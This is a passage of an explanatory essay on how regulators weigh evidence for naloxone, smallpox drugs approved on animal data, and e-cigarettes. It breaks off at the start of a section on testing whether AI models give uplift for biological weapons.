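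British researchers led by Mahesh Parmar, John Strang and Sheila Bird tried to fill the gap in evidence with a randomised trial called N-ALIVE. They chose people leaving prison, who have lost their tolerance to heroin and often return to their old dose. About 1 in 200 of those who had injected heroin died of an overdose within four weeks of release. The team calculated that even at that death rate, a full trial would need some 56,000 prisoners, so it began with a pilot in English prisons in May 2012. Each participant received a pack on release, and a randomly chosen half of the packs contained a naloxone injection. Take-home naloxone was not yet routine in English prisons, so the trial did not deny the control group anything it would otherwise have received.

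Sixteen prisons took part in the pilot, and most of the prisoners whom staff approached agreed to join. But the team stopped randomizing in December 2014, after 1,685 people, because former prisoners reported that only about a third of the naloxone doses had been used on the person who received the pack. The rest had been used on others who overdosed, such as friends or people using drugs with them.

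This was good for public health, where every life saved counts, but it made the trial unworkable. The researchers counted deaths only among the people they had randomized, so a participant who revived a friend outside the trial did not affect the result. If the friend was in the control group, the rescue made naloxone look less effective.

As a rough calculation, suppose that naloxone would cut deaths among participants by 30% if every dose were used on the person who carried it. If only a third are used that way, the reduction is about 10%. The number of people a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a 10% reduction takes about ten times as many people as detecting a 30% reduction. A trial planned for 56,000 prisoners would need more than half a million.

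Assigning naloxone to individuals works as a trial design only if the naloxone affects just the person assigned to receive it. People carry naloxone largely to use on each other, so more money or a longer trial would not have fixed the design. The pilot also recorded nine deaths within 12 weeks of release among about 1,550 people, too few to draw useful conclusions about mortality.

### Scotland supplies the whole country

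In January 2011, without waiting for the trial, Scotland became the first country with a national naloxone programme. The programme trained people at risk and gave them kits, both in the community and on release from prison. In 2016, Bird and three colleagues published a before-and-after comparison of the share of all opioid-related deaths that occurred within four weeks of release from prison.

| | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 |
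|---|---|---|
| Opioid-related deaths | 1,970 | 1,212 |
| Of these, within four weeks of release | 193 | 76 |
| Share | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| Deaths soon after release, per year | 39 | 25 |
| All other opioid-related deaths, per year | 355 | 379 |

The share fell by 36%. If it had stayed at 9.8%, there would have been about 42 more deaths soon after release over those three years.

Using a share was a sensible way to get a comparison group from national statistics. If heroin had become weaker or scarcer across Scotland, deaths should have fallen among both former prisoners and everyone else, and the share would barely have moved. Deaths among everyone else instead rose slightly. However, the comparison can't rule out changes that affected only former prisoners. The share would have fallen without any naloxone if fewer people who inject drugs were going to prison, or if prisons were treating more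 of them with methadone.

Scotland averaged 394 opioid-related deaths a year before its naloxone programme and 404 a year after it began. Naloxone may have stopped the total from rising further, but a before-and-after comparison of a whole country cannot show that.

The decision to go ahead still looks right. Scotland issued about 12,000 kits in the three years for roughly £225,000, or about £5,400 per death prevented if the estimate of 42 is correct. If the programme prevented only a tenth as many deaths, the cost would be £54,000 each, still cheap by the standards of most health services. Naloxone has almost no effect on someone who has not taken opioids, and its main side effect in those who have is sudden withdrawal. Because naloxone is cheap and carries little risk, a government needs much less evidence to supply it than to prescribe heroin, which costs far more and can stop a patient's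 breathing.

### Sixty-seven communities

The HEALing Communities Study randomized whole communities, which avoided most of the spillover that had undermined N-ALIVE. With more than $340 million from the US government, it enrolled 67 communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio, home to over eight million people. It randomly assigned 34 of them to start the program at once and 33 to wait. The first group chose from measures that included naloxone distribution, wider access to drugs such as methadone, and safer prescribing of opioid painkillers.

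The researchers hoped to cut opioid overdose deaths by 40%. In June 2024 they reported that between July 2021 and June 2022 the death rate was 47.2 per 100,000 in the first group and 51.7 in the waiting communities. After adjustment, the rate was 9% lower in the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 24% lower to 9% higher).

So the trial ruled out the 40% reduction its planners had hoped for, at least under the conditions of that year, but it did not show that the measures were useless. Opioids were killing about 80,000 Americans a year, so a 9% reduction nationwide would have meant about 7,000 fewer deaths a year. The trial was limited by the number of communities, not the number of residents. Judging by the width of the interval, a trial would need around 500 communities to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

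The timing made a clear result even less likely. COVID-19 disrupted the work, and the communities had started only 38% of their eventual 615 activities when the year of measurement began. Fentanyl was also spreading. Naloxone and addiction treatment were expanding across the United States, including in the waiting communities, and no ethics committee would have let the researchers prevent that. The trial therefore compared more help with somewhat less help, a smaller contrast than between help and no help.

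Even a statistically significant fall in deaths would not have shown whether naloxone, methadone or something else caused it, because each community chose its own mixture of activities. This randomized trial was therefore open to the same objection that the WHO panel had made to the Swiss programme. The German researchers could separate the effects of heroin and counselling by randomizing each of them, but randomizing three or four community measures in the same way would have divided 67 communities into groups too small to compare.

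The US Food and Drug Administration approved a naloxone nasal spray for over-the-counter sale in March 2023 without waiting for the trial's results, which appeared fifteen months later.

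## Smallpox and anthrax drugs: approval on animal evidence

The FDA could approve a naloxone spray without waiting for a community trial because doctors had given people naloxone for decades. No smallpox drug has such a record. Vaccination wiped out the disease in the 1970s, so there are no patients to treat, and researchers cannot ethically infect volunteers with a virus that may kill them. Inhaled anthrax is nearly as hard to study because it is deadly and human cases are very rare. Governments still want drugs for both diseases in case someone uses smallpox or anthrax as a weapon.

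A US regulation sets out in advance what evidence the FDA will accept when the decisive human trial would be unethical. This makes smallpox treatment a useful case, even though it is not harm reduction.

### The Animal Rule

The regulation, usually called the Animal Rule, appeared in FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002). It lets a company use animal studies to show that a drug works against a lethal or permanently disabling biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substance. The rule applies only when testing the drug's effectiveness in people would be unethical, studying it after an accident or attack is not feasible, and there is no other route to approval. FDA makes the final decision about whether human testing would be unethical, though it may consult ethics boards.

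The animal evidence must meet four conditions:

1. *Mechanism.* Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the drug prevents or reduces it.
2. *Species.* The drug works in more than one species expected to respond as humans would. One species is enough if it is a sufficiently well-studied model of the human response.
3. *Outcome.* The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
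4. *Dose.* Data from animals and people allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

The FDA acknowledged "countless examples" of treatments that had helped animals but then failed in people. When a commenter suggested that repeated studies in one species should be enough, the agency replied that repetition makes the animal result more credible, but finding the same result in a second species makes it more likely to apply to humans.

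Another commenter wanted to drop the condition about mechanism. FDA agreed that people had used quinine and the first smallpox vaccine successfully before they accepted that germs cause disease. If a drug works in human trials, nobody has to explain why. But without such trials, a mechanism shared by animals and people is one of the main reasons to expect the drug to work the same way in both. Bradford Hill thought nobody could insist on a mechanism, but he was mostly judging evidence about people.

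The rule relaxes only the requirements for proving effectiveness. Companies must still test the drug's safety in people, usually healthy volunteers. They must also plan a human study and carry it out if an outbreak or attack makes it feasible and ethical. FDA may withdraw approval if that study "fails to verify clinical benefit".

Two years before the rule, FDA approved the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for people who had inhaled anthrax spores. Researchers had shown that the drug reached levels in human blood at which infected animals were more likely to survive. Those blood levels were a surrogate outcome. Doctors also knew that ciprofloxacin worked against other bacterial infections in people, including pneumonia, so FDA relied on animal evidence for much less than it would have with a new drug.

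### Tecovirimat in macaques and rabbits

In 2018, the FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox. The drug blocks a protein that the smallpox virus and its relatives need to spread from cell to cell. In cell cultures, about the same concentrations of the drug inhibited smallpox virus and monkeypox virus, which causes mpox.

The main studies tested the drug against related viruses rather than smallpox itself. According to the drug's label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, researchers gave macaques a lethal dose of monkeypox virus and rabbits a lethal dose of rabbitpox virus. All the animals showed signs of disease by the fourth day after infection, and treatment then lasted 14 days.

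| Animals | Treatment began | Survived on placebo | Survived on tecovirimat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaques, study 1 | Day 4 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| Macaques, study 2 | Day 4 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Macaques, study 3 | Day 4 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| Macaques, study 3 | Day 5 | Same placebo group | 5 of 6 |
| Macaques, study 3 | Day 6 | Same placebo group | 3 of 6 |
| Rabbits, study 4 | Day 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
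| Rabbits, study 5 | Day 4 | No placebo group | 7 of 8 |

All 26 animals on placebo died. When every untreated animal dies, researchers can detect a benefit with very few animals, so six macaques per group were enough to give a clear answer. The result for treatment from day 6 was not statistically significant, and with only three macaques on placebo, the study could not show whether treatment that late helped.

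To choose a human dose, researchers measured drug levels in the blood of animals that survived. They estimated that the level needed to stay above 169 nanograms per millilitre between doses. In healthy adults who took 600 milligrams twice a day, the lowest level between doses averaged 845 nanograms per millilitre, five times that threshold. This method assumes that a given blood level is as effective in a person as in a macaque.

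The safety trial gave the drug to 359 healthy adults and a placebo to 90. Of those given the drug, 12% had headaches, compared with 8% of those given the placebo, and six people stopped taking the drug because of side effects. A trial that size can easily miss a rare danger. If a side effect affects one person in 120, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 359 would have had it.

### Four trials against mpox

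The European Union approved tecovirimat in January 2022 for smallpox, mpox, cowpox and complications of smallpox vaccination. Mpox then spread around the world, giving researchers enough patients to test the drug in people.

The PALM007 trial, reported in *Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection* (2025), took place in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the more severe type, clade I, circulates. Half the patients were 11 or younger, and 65% had more than 100 skin lesions. Zucker, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported STOMP, a trial against the milder clade II, in *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox*. Its organisers stopped enrolment after an interim analysis found no benefit, according to ACTG (2026), the research network that ran it. Two more trials tested the drug against clade II: UNITY, in Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland, and PLATINUM-UK, which recruited only 35 of a planned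 500 people.

All four trials randomly assigned patients to tecovirimat or a placebo. The results below come from the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2026), and the number of people in STOMP comes from CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*.

| Trial | People randomized | Outcome | Tecovirimat | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | 597 | Median time until no lesions were active | 7 days | 8 days |
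| STOMP | 412 | Estimated share with lesions resolved by day 29 | 83% | 84% |
| UNITY | 480 | Median time to complete healing | 17.5 days | 17.6 days |
| PLATINUM-UK | 35 | Median time until no lesions were active | 6 days | 6 days |

The one-day difference in PALM007 was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of healing ran from 3% slower to 31% faster with the drug. The drug did not significantly reduce pain or speed up clearance of the virus in any of the trials.

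The trials provide much less evidence about deaths. NEJM Clinician reported that 1.7% of patients in PALM007 died, fewer than in an earlier survey, but mortality was similar on the drug and the placebo. A trial would need about 2,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug halved a 1.7% risk of death, and PALM007 had about 300 in each. STOMP and UNITY also gave the drug openly to patients at high risk, so their randomized results provide little evidence about the people most likely to die.

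### How surrogate outcomes fail

A surrogate outcome is useful only if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome people care about. Researchers rely on this kind of prediction when they use HIV in returned syringes to estimate new infections, or harmless laboratory tasks to judge whether an AI model would help with weapons work. Tecovirimat helped animals in studies but did not speed healing in mpox patients, and there are several possible reasons for the difference.

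Macaques may respond differently from people. Testing a second species reduces this risk, but macaques and rabbits could both differ from humans in the same way. PALM007 is the closest check so far because its patients and the macaques in the original studies had the same clade of the virus. A wrong dose is an unlikely explanation for the trial's result, since the company's model of blood levels in healthy volunteers also fitted the patients' levels.

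The patients may have started treatment too late. On average, they began six to nine days after their first symptoms. Patients needed a visible lesion to join PALM007, and EMA thinks that the amount of clade I virus in the blood peaks slightly before lesions appear. The macaques in the original studies also had lesions when treatment began, but their infections had not yet peaked, so the two groups were at different stages of infection despite having similar visible symptoms.

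A newer experiment by the company that sells tecovirimat supports this explanation. It used macaques infected with clade II virus, which rarely kills them. The drug worked best when treatment began on day 2, before symptoms, and less well when it began on day 5. When treatment began on day 9 or 13, the drug did not reduce lesions or virus.

The evidence from patients is weaker. In PALM007, patients who started treatment within four days of their first symptoms healed at a 30% higher rate on the drug, but the confidence interval included no effect, and EMA treated the early-treatment findings as exploratory. In STOMP, patients who started early did slightly better on placebo. A company could explain away almost any failed antiviral trial by saying that treatment began too late, so the claim that earlier treatment works needs its own test. Researchers could test it in people who have been exposed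 to mpox but have no lesions yet.

The human trials may also have measured the wrong outcome. The original animal studies measured survival, while the mpox trials measured how quickly skin lesions healed. A drug could prevent deaths or serious complications without making lesions heal faster. In UNITY, 10 people on tecovirimat and 18 on placebo developed new complications, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

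EMA noted that nobody has validated measurements of the amount of virus as markers of the drug's benefit. PALM007 patients with more virus at the start healed more slowly, but that does not prove that lowering the amount of virus speeds healing. In the newer macaque experiment, treatment from day 5 reduced lesions but had no significant effect on virus in the blood, so a researcher relying on blood tests alone would have missed the benefit.

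### What the mpox trials imply for smallpox

If late treatment explains the mpox results, tecovirimat might still help smallpox patients whom doctors treat early, such as contacts of a known case. If the problem was that the trials measured healing instead of survival, the drug might still save lives. But if macaques respond to the drug differently from people, it may well fail against smallpox too. The trials cannot distinguish between these explanations.

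European regulators ended tecovirimat's approval for mpox but kept its other uses, including smallpox. Because the human data were incomplete, the EU had approved the drug on condition that regulators reassess it every year, and the third reassessment raised doubts about its effectiveness. The European Commission ordered a full review in July 2025. It ended the mpox approval on 29 May 2026, 21 months after the first PALM007 results, according to EMA's *Tecovirimat SIGA*. EMA argued that the mpox trials might not predict the drug's effect on smallpox, because smallpox takes a different course and doctors would use the drug in different circumstances.

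That argument is reasonable but awkward, because the macaques had mpox. Their results failed to predict the drug's effect on human mpox, and applying them to smallpox means extrapolating to a different virus as well as a different species. In the argument's favor, researchers designed the lethal macaque infection to resemble smallpox, whereas most mpox patients recover without treatment.

The smallpox approval is easier to defend by weighing the consequences of a mistake. Suppose that tecovirimat would save 10 of every 100 smallpox patients if it works, and that its side effects would kill 1 in 1,000 whether it works or not. The evidentiary threshold is then

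0.001 / (0.099 + 0.001) = 1%.

Doctors should therefore give it to smallpox patients if they think there is more than a 1% chance that it works, and the mpox trials are not strong enough evidence to lower the probability to 1%. Whether a government should stockpile it is harder to decide, because the same money could buy vaccines.

The trials tested the drug directly in mpox patients and found no benefit, so even a small harm, such as drug resistance, counts against using it for mpox. The EMA noted that resistant virus had appeared in some mpox patients after prolonged treatment, particularly those with weak immune systems, and warned against unnecessary prescribing.

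FDA approved tecovirimat only for smallpox, and PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Tpoxx*, a copy of the US prescribing information, still lists that use. The mpox trials are not the emergency study that the Animal Rule requires, because they did not test the drug against smallpox. Its use for mpox remains experimental in the United States, and CDC limits supplies from the national stockpile to eligible patients, according to its *Tecovirimat (TPOXX) for Treatment of Monkeypox*.

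### Why the politics stayed mild

Only two drug companies, one university physician and the National Institutes of Health commented on FDA's proposed rule, but politics still had some influence on it. The draft covered only drugs that offered a meaningful improvement over existing treatments. FDA dropped that limit after the anthrax deaths of 2001, arguing that some patients might be allergic to one drug and need another.

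Several features of these drugs help explain the lack of opposition. Nobody could argue that a smallpox drug encourages people to catch smallpox, whereas critics of needle exchanges and supervised consumption sites say they encourage drug use. The public would also see the patients as victims of an attack and not blame them for their illness. The drug stays in a warehouse until an attack happens, so it gives neighbours little reason to object.

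FDA also set its standard of evidence 16 years before it approved tecovirimat. Congress never set a standard for lifting its ban on funding needle exchanges, so opponents could always ask for more proof.

One commenter raised a more political concern, that the armed forces might order soldiers to take a drug that nobody had shown to work in people. FDA responded by requiring a plain-language notice telling patients that the drug's effectiveness had been studied only in animals. Soldiers could read the notice, but they would still have to take the drug if ordered to.

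## E-cigarettes: one body of evidence, different national rules

An e-cigarette, or vape, heats a liquid into a vapour that the user inhales, without burning anything. The liquid usually contains nicotine, the addictive drug in tobacco. Critics of e-cigarettes, like critics of needle exchanges, say that a measure meant to reduce harm also draws in new users, in this case teenagers who would never have smoked.

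Countries have responded to much the same research in very different ways. Stop-smoking services in England have given smokers free vape starter kits. Australia lets only pharmacies sell vapes. In the United States, a company must convince the FDA that its product will benefit public health before selling a vape. The agency has refused more than a million flavoured products.

### Do e-cigarettes help smokers quit?

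Researchers can ethically run a randomized trial of whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit because the control group gets an accepted treatment, as in the heroin trials. *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek, Phillips-Waller, Przulj and colleagues, 2019) reports a British trial that assigned 886 smokers to either an e-cigarette starter kit or up to three months of nicotine patches, gum or similar products. Both groups also had weekly counselling for at least four weeks. After a year, 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the other group. Breath tests confirmed participants' reports.

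Participants knew which product they had. Queen Mary University of London's *E-cigarettes more effective than nicotine replacement therapies, finds major UK clinical trial* acknowledges that people given patches might have tried less hard if they felt they had got the worse option. To reduce this risk, the team recruited only smokers with no strong preference.

Later trials support the same conclusion. Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, a review updated in August 2026, covers 80 studies with 29,861 adults. Of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes, 8 to 10 stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 of every 100 who use nicotine replacement. The reviewers are confident that e-cigarettes work better, but much less sure about side effects.

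Observational studies had suggested the opposite. In 2016 Sara Kalkhoran and Stanton Glantz pooled such studies and found that smokers who vaped had 28% lower odds of quitting than those who did not. The trials deserve much more trust on this question, because many of the observational studies recruited people who were vaping and still smoking, which left out everyone who had already quit by vaping.

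They still don't settle what doctors should recommend. In the British trial, 80% of the people who quit smoking in the e-cigarette group were still vaping after a year, while only 9% of those who quit in the other group were still using nicotine replacement. If success means giving up both cigarettes and nicotine products, at most 16 of 438 people succeeded with e-cigarettes and at least 31 of 446 with nicotine replacement. The e-cigarette group therefore had more people who quit smoking but fewer who also gave up nicotine products. The American College of Cardiology's *Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes vs. Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (2019) called it unclear whether doctors should endorse e-cigarettes. After the latest Cochrane update, the British epidemiologist John Britton told the Science Media Centre (2026) that stop-smoking services should promote vaping.

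### Cancer, heart disease and teenagers

No trial of e-cigarettes can run long enough to count cancers that take decades to appear. It is also hard to isolate the effects of vaping in observational studies, because most adults who vape have also smoked. In 2019 Bhatta and Glantz reported that Americans who vaped were more likely to have had a heart attack. The journal retracted the paper the next year because the analysis had not established whether the heart attacks came before the vaping. Bradford Hill included this question of timing, which he called temporality, among his viewpoints for judging causation.

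Meanwhile, researchers rely on surrogate outcomes. Maciej Goniewicz and colleagues (2018) tested about 5,000 Americans for nicotine and toxic chemicals. Levels were between 10% and 98% lower in people who only vaped than in people who only smoked, depending on the substance. People who did both did not have lower levels than people who only smoked. Lower exposure probably means less disease, but disease may not fall in proportion to exposure.

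Researchers also cannot give nicotine to teenagers to see whether they take up smoking, so they follow teenagers who have chosen to vape. Samir Soneji and colleagues (2017) combined nine such studies of young people who had never smoked. About 30% of those who had tried vaping later tried cigarettes, compared with 8% of the rest. The odds were still about 3.6 times as high after adjustment for the risk factors the studies had recorded.

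The main objection to calling this a gateway effect is common liability, the idea that the same traits lead people to try both products. An invented example shows how much of the association this could explain. Suppose that a fifth of teenagers are risk-takers, of whom 50% will vape and 40% will smoke. Among the others, 5% will vape and 4% will smoke, and vaping has no effect on smoking in either group. Then 30% of the vapers and 8% of the non-vapers will smoke, almost exactly what Soneji and colleagues found.

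The example depends on a trait that makes both habits ten times as likely, and researchers can measure some of what makes teenagers take risks. Common liability is therefore unlikely to explain the whole association, but it may explain most of it, as Sooyong Kim and Arielle Selya (2020) concluded from a national survey of American students.

Trends provide a separate check on whether vaping leads young people to smoke. The share of American high-school students who smoked fell from about 16% in 2011 to 6% in 2019, while the share who vaped rose to more than a quarter. By 2024 fewer than 2% smoked. Roll Call reports that the number of young people who vaped also fell, from 5 million in 2019 to 1.63 million in 2024. If vaping had a gateway effect large enough to outweigh everything else that was reducing smoking, smoking would have risen, but these figures cannot show whether there was a smaller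 effect.

Smoking might also have fallen faster without vaping. Sam Egger and colleagues (2025) used an interrupted time series to study 14- and 15-year-olds in New Zealand. They estimated that 6.6% would have tried smoking by 2023 if the trend from before vaping had continued, but 12.6% actually had. The estimate assumes that a steep decline would have continued for more than a decade. Estimating vaping's net effect on a population requires combining these uncertain figures with its equally uncertain long-term harm.

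### How experts arrived at "95% less harmful"

The best-known estimate of that harm came from a panel of experts convened by the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs. *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes how the panel compared 12 products on 14 kinds of harm, half to the user and half to other people. The panel used multi-criteria decision analysis, which combines separate judgments into one score.

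For each kind of harm, the experts gave the worst product 100 points and scored the others against it. They then decided how much each kind of harm mattered, multiplied each score by that weight and added up the results. Suppose there were only two kinds, cancer with a weight of 0.6 and addiction with 0.4. A product scoring 2 for cancer and 40 for addiction would get

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 40 = 17.2.

Swapping the weights would raise the total to 24.8 without any change in the evidence.

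Nutt and colleagues gave cigarettes an overall score of 100, small cigars 64 and pipes 21. Every other product scored 15 or less, and e-cigarettes scored about 4. In 2015 Public Health England, then the government's health agency, used the panel's scores for harm to users to support its statement that vaping was around 95% less harmful than smoking.

An editorial in *The Lancet* called the basis for this "extraordinarily flimsy". The panel admitted in its paper that hard evidence was lacking on most harms for most products, and that the experts had been chosen without formal criteria. One member advised an e-cigarette distributor, and another had consulted for companies that sold treatments for tobacco dependence. Thomas Eissenberg and colleagues (2020) added that newer, more powerful devices might carry different risks from those the panel had considered.

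Public Health England replied that it had not relied on the panel alone. Most of the chemicals that make smoke dangerous were absent from vapour or present at much lower levels. Panel members also defended their scores, though they preferred to say that smoking was 20 times as harmful as vaping. The Royal College of Physicians' *Nicotine without smoke* (2016) similarly judged that the long-term harm of vaping was unlikely to exceed 5% of that of smoking.

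Expert scoring is a reasonable way to make a judgment explicit when a decision cannot wait for data, but a figure like "95%" can be mistaken for a measurement. The chemistry strongly supports the claim that vaping is much less harmful than smoking, but it does not show whether the right figure is 95% or 80%.

The difference matters to regulators. If vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking, the health gain from one smoker switching completely to vaping offsets the harm to 19 people who take up vaping and would otherwise have used no nicotine. If it does 20%, that gain offsets the harm to only four such people.

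### "Light" cigarettes and the industry's record

Before e-cigarettes, tobacco companies had promoted low-tar "light" cigarettes as safer, starting in the 1960s. Many had tiny ventilation holes in the filter. Smoking machines drew in air through these holes and recorded less tar, but smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, took deeper puffs or smoked more. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

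Machine-measured tar was a poor surrogate outcome because people did not puff on cigarettes the way the machine did. The toxin tests on people who vape are better evidence in this respect because they measure what reaches the body, however someone puffs.

The companies had also paid for research and publicity meant to make the link between smoking and disease look unsettled. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the manufacturer Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major American companies had defrauded the public for decades, including by marketing light cigarettes as less harmful when they knew they were not.

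Some of the same companies now sell e-cigarettes. Altria, which makes Marlboro cigarettes in the United States, bought 35% of the e-cigarette company Juul in 2018. When Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year to a new foundation for ending smoking, the World Health Organization told governments not to work with the foundation. Even the Royal College of Physicians, which supported vaping, discussed how the industry might undermine tobacco control.

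This record is a good reason to demand open data and independent replication from manufacturers. It is a weaker reason to doubt the British trial, which public and charitable money funded. Too much distrust also gives smokers little reason to switch to vaping. In a 2023 survey in England, 57% of smokers thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking.

### The American public-health test

In 2009 Congress gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco and banned companies from calling cigarettes "light" without the agency's permission. The law also requires the FDA to refuse a new tobacco product unless the applicant shows that it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must weigh the risks and benefits to the whole population, considering how likely users are to stop and non-users are to start.

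No trial can answer this net-effect question, and the FDA assessed the risk to teenagers and the benefit to adults separately. For the risk, it relied on surveys showing that flavours were a major attraction for teenagers. To establish the benefit, it wanted a randomized trial, a long-term cohort study or something comparably robust showing that the particular flavoured product helped adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one. The FDA therefore counted general evidence against a product but required product-specific evidence in its favour. This difference is defensible because a company can test its product on adult smokers, while nobody can ethically test it on teenagers. However, many small manufacturers had no such studies of adults.

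Manufacturers complained that earlier FDA guidance had led them to expect a lower standard. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of this argument in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), holding that Congress had left the agency broad discretion over what evidence to require. But the FDA had called marketing plans critical and then had not read them. The Court sent that issue back to a lower court, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials* (2025).

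The Supreme Court also left open whether the FDA should have set its standard through a public rule. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that the demand for comparative evidence was in effect a binding rule, so the agency should first have invited public comment, as it had for the Animal Rule. By then the FDA had authorized 45 e-cigarette products out of more than six million applications. The same month, the Ninth Circuit upheld the FDA's refusal to authorize fruit- and candy-flavoured vapes, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban For Flavored And 'Zero-Nicotine' Vapes* (2026).

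The agency had already changed course in one case. On 5 May 2026 it authorized four products from a company called Glas, including the first it had authorized in flavours other than tobacco or menthol. FDA (2026) explained that users must prove their age with government identification and pair the device with a phone. In tests, most adults could do this but teenagers and young adults could not.

ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) later reported an internal memo showing that the mango and blueberry versions were not significantly better than a tobacco flavour at helping smokers switch. According to the memo, Glas did not need to show an added benefit, because few young people would be able to use the device. This reasoning fits the legal test, since a smaller risk needs a smaller benefit to outweigh it. But the result of a supervised test of the lock is another surrogate outcome,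 and does not show what happens when an older friend unlocks the device. The FDA required the company to monitor how well its safeguards worked. In August it also authorized an updated Juul device with age verification, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026).

Three days after the Glas decision, the FDA went further and issued guidance that made enforcement a low priority for some unauthorized products while their applications are under review (Hogan Lovells, *FDA establishes enforcement priorities policy for unauthorized ENDS and nicotine pouch products*). The products remain illegal (National Law Review, 2026). Senior officials in the FDA's tobacco centre had not expected the change, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

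Health groups sued in July, arguing in *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint* (2026) that the guidance lets large numbers of products bypass the review that Congress required. On 28 September, FDA (2026) announced that it was reconsidering its application rules in light of its experience and the court cases.

### Shops in Britain, pharmacies in Australia

Britain treats e-cigarettes as consumer goods. A manufacturer must notify the medicines regulator and limit nicotine to 20 milligrams per millilitre, but it does not have to prove a public-health benefit. In 2023 the government announced it would offer starter kits to up to a million smokers in England.

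Vaping among British teenagers had risen sharply, much of it with cheap disposable devices. Britain banned the sale of single-use vapes from June 2025, partly to reduce litter, and scheduled a tax of £2.20 per 10 millilitres of liquid for October 2026. The Tobacco and Vapes Bill, introduced in 2024, was designed to let ministers restrict flavours, packaging and shop displays. These measures target what attracts teenagers but leave vapes on sale to adult smokers.

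Australia began with the opposite presumption. From October 2021 people needed a prescription to buy nicotine vapes legally, and from July 2024 only pharmacies could sell any vape. Since October 2024 adults in states that allow it have been able to buy vapes with up to 20 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre without a prescription, after talking to a pharmacist. Pharmacies can stock only tobacco, mint and menthol flavours. The government has not approved any of these products as medicines, so pharmacists supply them without the proof of effectiveness that a medicine normally needs.

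The American system is stricter than the others in some ways and looser in others. The Glas products contain 50 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre, two and a half times the limit in British shops or for Australian sales without a prescription. Illegal sales also make all three systems hard to evaluate. Flavoured disposables stayed widely available in the United States despite the refusals, and Australian shops kept selling vapes under the counter. Differences in national smoking rates would therefore reflect enforcement and many other factors as well as the law.

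### How values change the threshold

Two regulators can agree on the evidence and still write different rules because they set different evidentiary thresholds. Suppose that allowing a fruit flavour would lead 100 young people who would otherwise have used no nicotine to take up vaping. Suppose also that 20 more smokers will switch completely to vaping if the flavour helps smokers, and none will if it doesn't.

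If a lifetime of smoking does 1 unit of harm and vaping does 5% of that, the young people lose 5 units in total whether or not the flavour helps the smokers. The smokers gain 20 × 0.95 = 19 units if the flavour helps them. The result is a net benefit of 14 if it helps and a net loss of 5 if it doesn't, so the threshold is 5 / (14 + 5), or 26%.

| Assumption | Harm to young people | Possible gain to smokers | Threshold for allowing the flavour |
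|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking | 5 | 19 | 26% |
| The same, but harm to young people counts double | 10 | 19 | 53% |
| The same as the first row, but 10 of the 100 go on to smoke because they vaped | 14.5 | 19 | 76% |
| Vaping does 20% of the harm of smoking | 20 | 16 | Never allow it |

The third and fourth rows change factual assumptions, which better cohort studies or decades of health records might help to establish. The second row changes only a value judgment about how much weight to give harm to young people. One official might count that harm double because young people are less able to judge the risk of addiction, while another might answer that smokers face a much more immediate danger.

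Regulators can also try to change the numbers. An age lock is meant to cut the number of new users below 100 while still letting the 20 smokers switch. Australia's pharmacy rule has a similar purpose, but it probably stops some of the 20 from switching, because cigarettes are easier to buy than vapes. If illegal sellers supply teenagers anyway, the rule may keep those smokers from switching without protecting many young people.

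If two regulators both think there is a 40% chance that the flavour helps smokers, the one using the first row should allow it and the one using the second should refuse it. A larger trial would bring them to the same decision only if it moved that probability below 26% or above 53%.

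## AI and biological weapons: testing a harmless substitute

Researchers studying e-cigarettes can count the people who smoke and vape, but those studying biological weapons have almost no cases to count. AI companies and governments want to know whether a model would enable someone to make a biological weapon they could not have made without it. They use the term "uplift" for how much a model increases what a person can do. No ethical trial could directly measure uplift for making biological weapons.

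Waiting for real events would not help either. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. If AI doubled that risk, such an outbreak would still happen only about once in 170 years, which is too rare for anyone to detect the change.

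### What researchers measure instead

The easiest substitute to run is a written biology test, and models do very well on these. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model's score is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do with its answers.

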